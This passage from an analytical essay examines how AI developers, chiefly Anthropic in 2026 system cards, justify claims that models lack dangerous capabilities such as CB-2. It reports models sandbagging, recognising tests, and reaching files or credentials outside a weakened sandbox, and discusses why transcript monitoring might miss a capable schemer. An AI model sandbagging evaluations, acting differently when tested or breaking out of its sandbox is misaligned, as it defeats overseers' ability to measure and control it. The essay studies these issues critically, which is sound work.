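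A claim about the model itself doesn't depend on anyone's budget, but sandbagging could undermine it, a problem Goemans and colleagues consider less relevant to misuse by people. Anthropic therefore doesn't rely on inability alone. In its *Risk Report* (2026), the claim that models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities" is only one of eight. Others concern how likely the models are to be misaligned and whether safeguards would limit the damage. Anthropic also says it could be wrong because the models may be better at acting covertly than it believes, their abilities may change suddenly with scale, or they may recognise tests more often than it thinks.

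Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 was more likely than earlier recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. In tests with a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside it in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. The lower rate may mean that the model is better behaved, or that it is better at recognising tests.

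### How system cards rule out a threshold

Developers publish many of their inability claims in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's cards from 2026 already show the change that Buhl and colleagues predicted. Anthropic treats its leading models as having reached CB-1, the level at which a model could help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It relies on safeguards at that level but still claims inability for CB-2, where a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons.

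In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the model fell short of CB-2. Three weeks later, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, it ruled out CB-2 mainly by comparison with Mythos 5.1, because Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from that model and had not improved on several of the weaknesses Anthropic had considered disqualifying. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5* describes similar reasoning in July, when Anthropic found Claude Opus 5 about as capable as Mythos and concluded that it didn't cross the thresholds that Mythos hadn't crossed.

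Judging a model by comparing it with one already assessed is a sensible way to save effort, but any mistake in the first assessment carries over to the second. If there is a 10% chance that Anthropic misjudged Mythos 5.1, there is roughly the same chance that it misjudged Opus 5.5 for the same reason. OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with o3 had this weakness too.

The strength of an inability claim also depends on why the model fell short. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic attributed Opus 5's shortcomings in biology to unproductive checking of its own work and a tendency to over-engineer. Better instructions or a better scaffold might correct these habits, so they are weaker evidence of a limit than missing knowledge would be.

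Mythos 5.2 followed in November. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, so a claim of inability for either has to hold without those safeguards. Anthropic again judged that the model had not reached CB-2, partly based on tests with teams of experts. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic doesn't say what result would have changed its conclusion. Without a stated threshold, outsiders can't tell how close the model came to CB-2 or whether Anthropic would have moved the threshold after a higher score.

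Anthropic used a model to check a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from Claude Opus 4.6's dangerous-capability tests for signs of sandbagging or refusal. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, doubts that this would catch a capable schemer, because it depends on the tested model revealing its intentions in writing. Anthropic thinks a model might sometimes hide its intentions but is unlikely to do so every time. This is plausible if the model sandbags on many tests, but one that held back on only a few, as Oak did in the auditing game, would leave much less evidence to find.

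The margin for an inability claim is thinnest in AI research. In the card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic said that the model was far from replacing its researchers, that its measures did not show a sustained doubling in the pace of development attributable to AI, and that external testing was consistent with this. But Mowshowitz complained in July that Anthropic's autonomy tests were saturated and so no longer put an upper bound on what a model can do. In November he contrasted the company's conclusion with METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic, which was about 1.9 times and possibly as much as 3. The central estimate is just below two and the upper figure is above it, so these figures support a claim that Anthropic has not shown a doubling but do not rule one out.
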